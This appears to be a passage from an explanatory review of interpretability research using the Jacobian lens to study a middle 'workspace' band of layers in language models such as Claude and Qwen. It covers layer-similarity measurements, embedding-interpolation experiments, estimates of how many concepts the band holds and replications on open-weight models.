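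The boundaries come partly from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which the researchers used to compare the J-lens vectors, rather than the activations, of each pair of layers. They found an early block covering about a third of the network, a long middle block and a short late one, which they call "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". Some models changed more gradually or had smaller blocks inside the large ones, and the researchers point out that sampling only some of the layers makes the edges look sharper than they are.

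Four more statistics changed at similar depths:

| Statistic | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top readout tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis of the readout's scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top token stays the same at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
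| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors use | Small | Much larger | Rises again |

Kurtosis here describes the scores over the vocabulary, not outlier dimensions in the residual stream, so a high value means that a few tokens stand out. The persistence of the top token suggests that the middle band carries topics or tasks that last for several words, whereas the last layers deal with each next token in turn.

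All five measurements use the same matrices J_ℓ, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements would be. If J_ℓ maps its inputs into a few directions in the early layers, the vectors for different tokens become nearly alike, and the readout can't single out a concept, however much information the stream contains. In the last layers, J_ℓ approaches the identity matrix because few layers remain, so the readout has to approach the model's output.

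Ostrow and Qian (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the averaging also favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across token positions and behave consistently across contexts. The choice of directions may therefore explain some of the persistence in the table. It may also partly explain why the Anthropic researchers found that MLP blocks in the band amplify J-lens vectors up to ten times as strongly as random directions. Ostrow and Qian take no position on whether such directions form a "workspace".

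### Does the lens simply fail in the early layers?

An empty readout from the first third could mean that those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens can't read them. The Anthropic researchers say they don't know which is true. Most of the network lies between an early layer and the output, and a single average matrix is a crude substitute for so many layers. If a direction makes "Paris" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely, by the same amount, in the other half, its average effect is zero. The lens then doesn't detect it, even though it changes the probability of "Paris" in every context.

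Later work shows that the lens itself causes at least some of the problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some source positions contribute very noisy Jacobians that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and combines them using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also borrows from the R-lens, a variant designed to be more faithful in early layers. J++ found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens. They present the work as preliminary, and better readouts overall don't establish where the readable band begins, but using J++ to measure the start of the band again would help settle that.

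*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the places where the J-lens stops working may reflect the architecture, because the lens comes from the model's own local behaviour, not from training on an objective. But a change in how well one matrix approximates the later layers doesn't by itself show that the stream represents something different.

The Anthropic researchers also found a sign of a boundary at this depth without using the lens. They compared the output directions of MLP neurons with the weights of attention heads in the next layer. Some heads matched those directions unusually well around the start of the band, but the effect faded soon afterwards. The effect was modest, and a separate experiment gives better evidence.

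### Half France, half China

In that experiment, the researchers gave the model inputs that no real text could produce. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

$$e_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

With α at 0, the input is country B, and with α at 1 it is country A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α from 0 to 1 in each. At every layer, they then measured how far the activation had moved along the line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A:

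$$s^{\ell}(\alpha) = \frac{(h^{\ell}_{\alpha}-h^{\ell}_{B})\cdot(h^{\ell}_{A}-h^{\ell}_{B})}{\lVert h^{\ell}_{A}-h^{\ell}_{B}\rVert^{2}}$$

This share is 0 at one end and 1 at the other by definition, and it uses neither the J-lens nor the unembedding.

In the early layers, activations changed smoothly with the input mixture, so an input that was 60% France gave an activation roughly 60% of the way to France. From about 38% of the depth, activations were near one end or the other and switched between them at a threshold. The early result fits the idea that the early layers stay closely tied to the embedding, but it doesn't show that they keep the embedding's format, because a network that only rotated its vectors would track the mixture just as well.

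The switch develops over a considerable range of layers, which looks more like a gradual transition than a border at 38% of the depth. The change in α needed to raise the share from 10% to 90% fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the depth. In the most evenly balanced mixtures, the part of the activation along J-lens vectors had mostly settled on one country halfway through the network, but in many trials the rest of the activation settled only further into the band.

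A sharp switch can also come from many small steps, with no special layer. Suppose each layer replaces the share *s* with

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+(1-s)^2}$$

A share of 0.60 becomes 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, while a share of 0.40 moves towards zero at the same rate. If every layer did this, the switch would keep getting sharper with depth, but in the experiment it stayed about equally sharp from the start of the band onward. This suggests that what the layers do really changes, unless the switch was already too narrow for further sharpening to show.

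The result also bears on the bottleneck claim, because the middle layers seem to drop a detail of the input. After the switch, 70% France and 90% France look almost the same. But the share only measures position along one line, so the exact mixture might still affect the activation in other directions. Ordinary text also never contains such mixtures, so a model could suppress them without losing anything that a real prompt could contain.

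### How much the J-lens vectors carry

The middle layers may hold ideas in the form of words the model might say, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates how many they hold at a time. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of J-lens vectors with positive weights, adding vectors until the next one improves the match no more than a random direction would. Almost no vectors passed this test in the first third of the network, while the median in the middle band was about 25.

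They call the set of all such sums the "J-space". *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term for the range of layers instead. The vectors explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained.

*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, states that the J-space holds "only a few dozen concepts at a time". The experiments support a smaller number for unrelated ideas. The model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers checked which of the words were among the top 25 readout tokens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read appeared somewhere in the band, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few words, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. Evidently, many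 J-lens vectors can together represent one idea, such as the category "animal".

The J-space influences some answers more than its share of variance would suggest. In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They had separately recorded an activation vector for each item and split it into a J-space part, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the J-space parts of two items, the new item was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainders instead, rescaled to the same size, this happened in 5% of trials.

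The two-step questions are a fairer test than naming an item, which favours vectors chosen for their effect on words. In the two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest of the concept did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space part at its original value in every layer. Most of the influence from outside the J-space therefore passed through the J-space before it affected the answer.

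Other abilities don't depend much on the J-space. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a wide range of layers, scores for two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but scores for judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be bookkeeping. The features the researchers found there with sparse autoencoders included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for the loop variable in code.

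A limit of about 25 vectors isn't an information bottleneck in the sense the bottleneck claim requires, because the rest of the stream continues alongside them. Attention can also fetch a word from an earlier position after that word has dropped out of the current readout. The choice of vectors alone could also carry a lot of information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2^330 ways to choose 25 of them, enough to specify about 20 tokens exactly, even without counting the weights on the vectors. A real model won't use all these combinations, but the number 25 alone doesn't imply heavy compression.

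### Early and late parts of the band

Different layers within the middle band do different things. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens readout of Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first at about 71% of the depth and 42 first about eight percentage points later. It ranked the answer, 49, first only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model depended on the intermediate results at these depths. This helps to explain why rearranging the middle layers of Llama 2 hurt its math performance so much, since a layer that doubles 21 needs an earlier layer to produce it.

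The same vector can also have different uses at different depths. The researchers wrote 63 descriptions that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" between 75% and 92% of the depth made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it between 38% and 54% hardly affected correct naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. So the model seems to use the concept at the earlier depths to decide what to say, and at the later depths to prepare the word.

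### Tests on open models

The Anthropic researchers worked with Claude models, whose weights aren't public. Elie Bakouch's *J-space, open models* extended the measurements to models with public weights. Anthropic's AI model Fable suggested some of the experiments, ran them almost autonomously and wrote the article, which Bakouch then edited with it. Bakouch describes everything except his introductory note as "vibe coded" and says he isn't an expert in the field. The data are public, so others can check the numbers, but the choice of experiments received less expert scrutiny than usual.

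In Qwen3-1.7B, CKA between different layers' J-lens vectors for 4,096 common tokens again showed an input block, a long middle block and a small output block. In the middle layers of the models studied, the vectors for those tokens spread over only 200 to 600 effective directions, as measured by the participation ratio. Vectors for related words tend to point in similar directions, so a layer can have thousands of named directions without that many being independent.

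Bakouch also tested whether ideas persist for longer in the middle layers than in the others. He fitted a separate Jacobian for each distance between the position where the stream changes and the position where the output responds. At first, the effect of a change in the middle band seemed to barely weaken between about 12 and 96 tokens later. But those texts were only 128 tokens long, so he could measure the longest distances only from positions near the start.

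With 4,096-token texts, the plateau disappeared. In Qwen, the effect after 96 tokens was 26% of the effect after 12, compared with 56% in the short texts, and it kept shrinking steadily with distance. Changes in the early layers lasted longest, while those in the middle faded faster and those in the late layers fastest. If the middle worked like a short-term memory, one might expect changes to last longest there instead. The correction also makes the other results somewhat more credible, because it removed the finding that best fitted the workspace idea.

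In all six models in this test, the influence on later tokens dropped sharply at 60% to 70% of the depth, which Bakouch treats as the end of the middle band. This is well before the 92% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and closer to the 69% boundary that Westerhoff and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. It is also closer to the midpoint of Llama 3.1 70B, after which Csordás and colleagues found little effect on later tokens. The Anthropic researchers placed the end of their band partly where the readout begins to match the next token, so different definitions may explain some of the gap. Either way, models with blocky CKA maps don't necessarily have the same boundaries.

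### Do the middle layers have a format of their own?

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that an MLP neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of the layers they moved it to. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that the middle layers use a code of their own, because an early layer's output should turn into nonsense in the middle if the code there were different. However, the J-lens, which corrects for changes of format between layers, reads the middle better than the logit lens does, which might suggest a separate code.

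They also found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This matters for the test because it would be hard to tell whether an output had kept its meaning if it usually mixed unrelated concepts. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models' behaviour with neurons' output vectors about as well as with trained methods. That suggests the vectors have stable effects in different contexts, though it is less direct evidence about different layers.

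The J-lens results look harder to reconcile with a fixed format. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a token's J-lens vector is almost perpendicular to its row in the unembedding during the first third of the network. Their cosine similarity then rises to about 0.7 by 58% of the depth and approaches 1 at the end. So the direction that promotes "Paris" changes a good deal from layer to layer.

But that direction depends on what the later layers do, as well as on the format of the stream. Because each layer adds to the stream, the averaged Jacobian has a part that passes straight through and a part A that works through the later layers. If u is a token's row in the unembedding, its J-lens vector is

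$$u\,J_{\ell} = u\,(I + A_{\ell}) = u + u A_{\ell}$$

If the second term is perpendicular to the first and just as long, the cosine similarity with u is 0.71. A value near 0.7 can therefore mean that a vector affects the output about as much directly as it does through later layers. At earlier layers, the indirect effect can be larger than the direct one because more layers remain. The J-lens vectors would change direction with depth even if "Paris" written directly into the stream meant "Paris" at every layer.

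The middle layers can therefore be distinctive even if the format stays roughly fixed across layers, as long as they differ in which directions they use and what later layers do with them. If Shone and Dunlap's result holds generally, a change of format is a poor explanation for the middle band. But they studied open-weight models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the band's boundaries come from Claude. It would also help to know which layers "most" leaves out. If neurons' outputs lose their meaning mainly when they cross into the first or last few layers, those layers do have their own formats, as the three-region view predicts.
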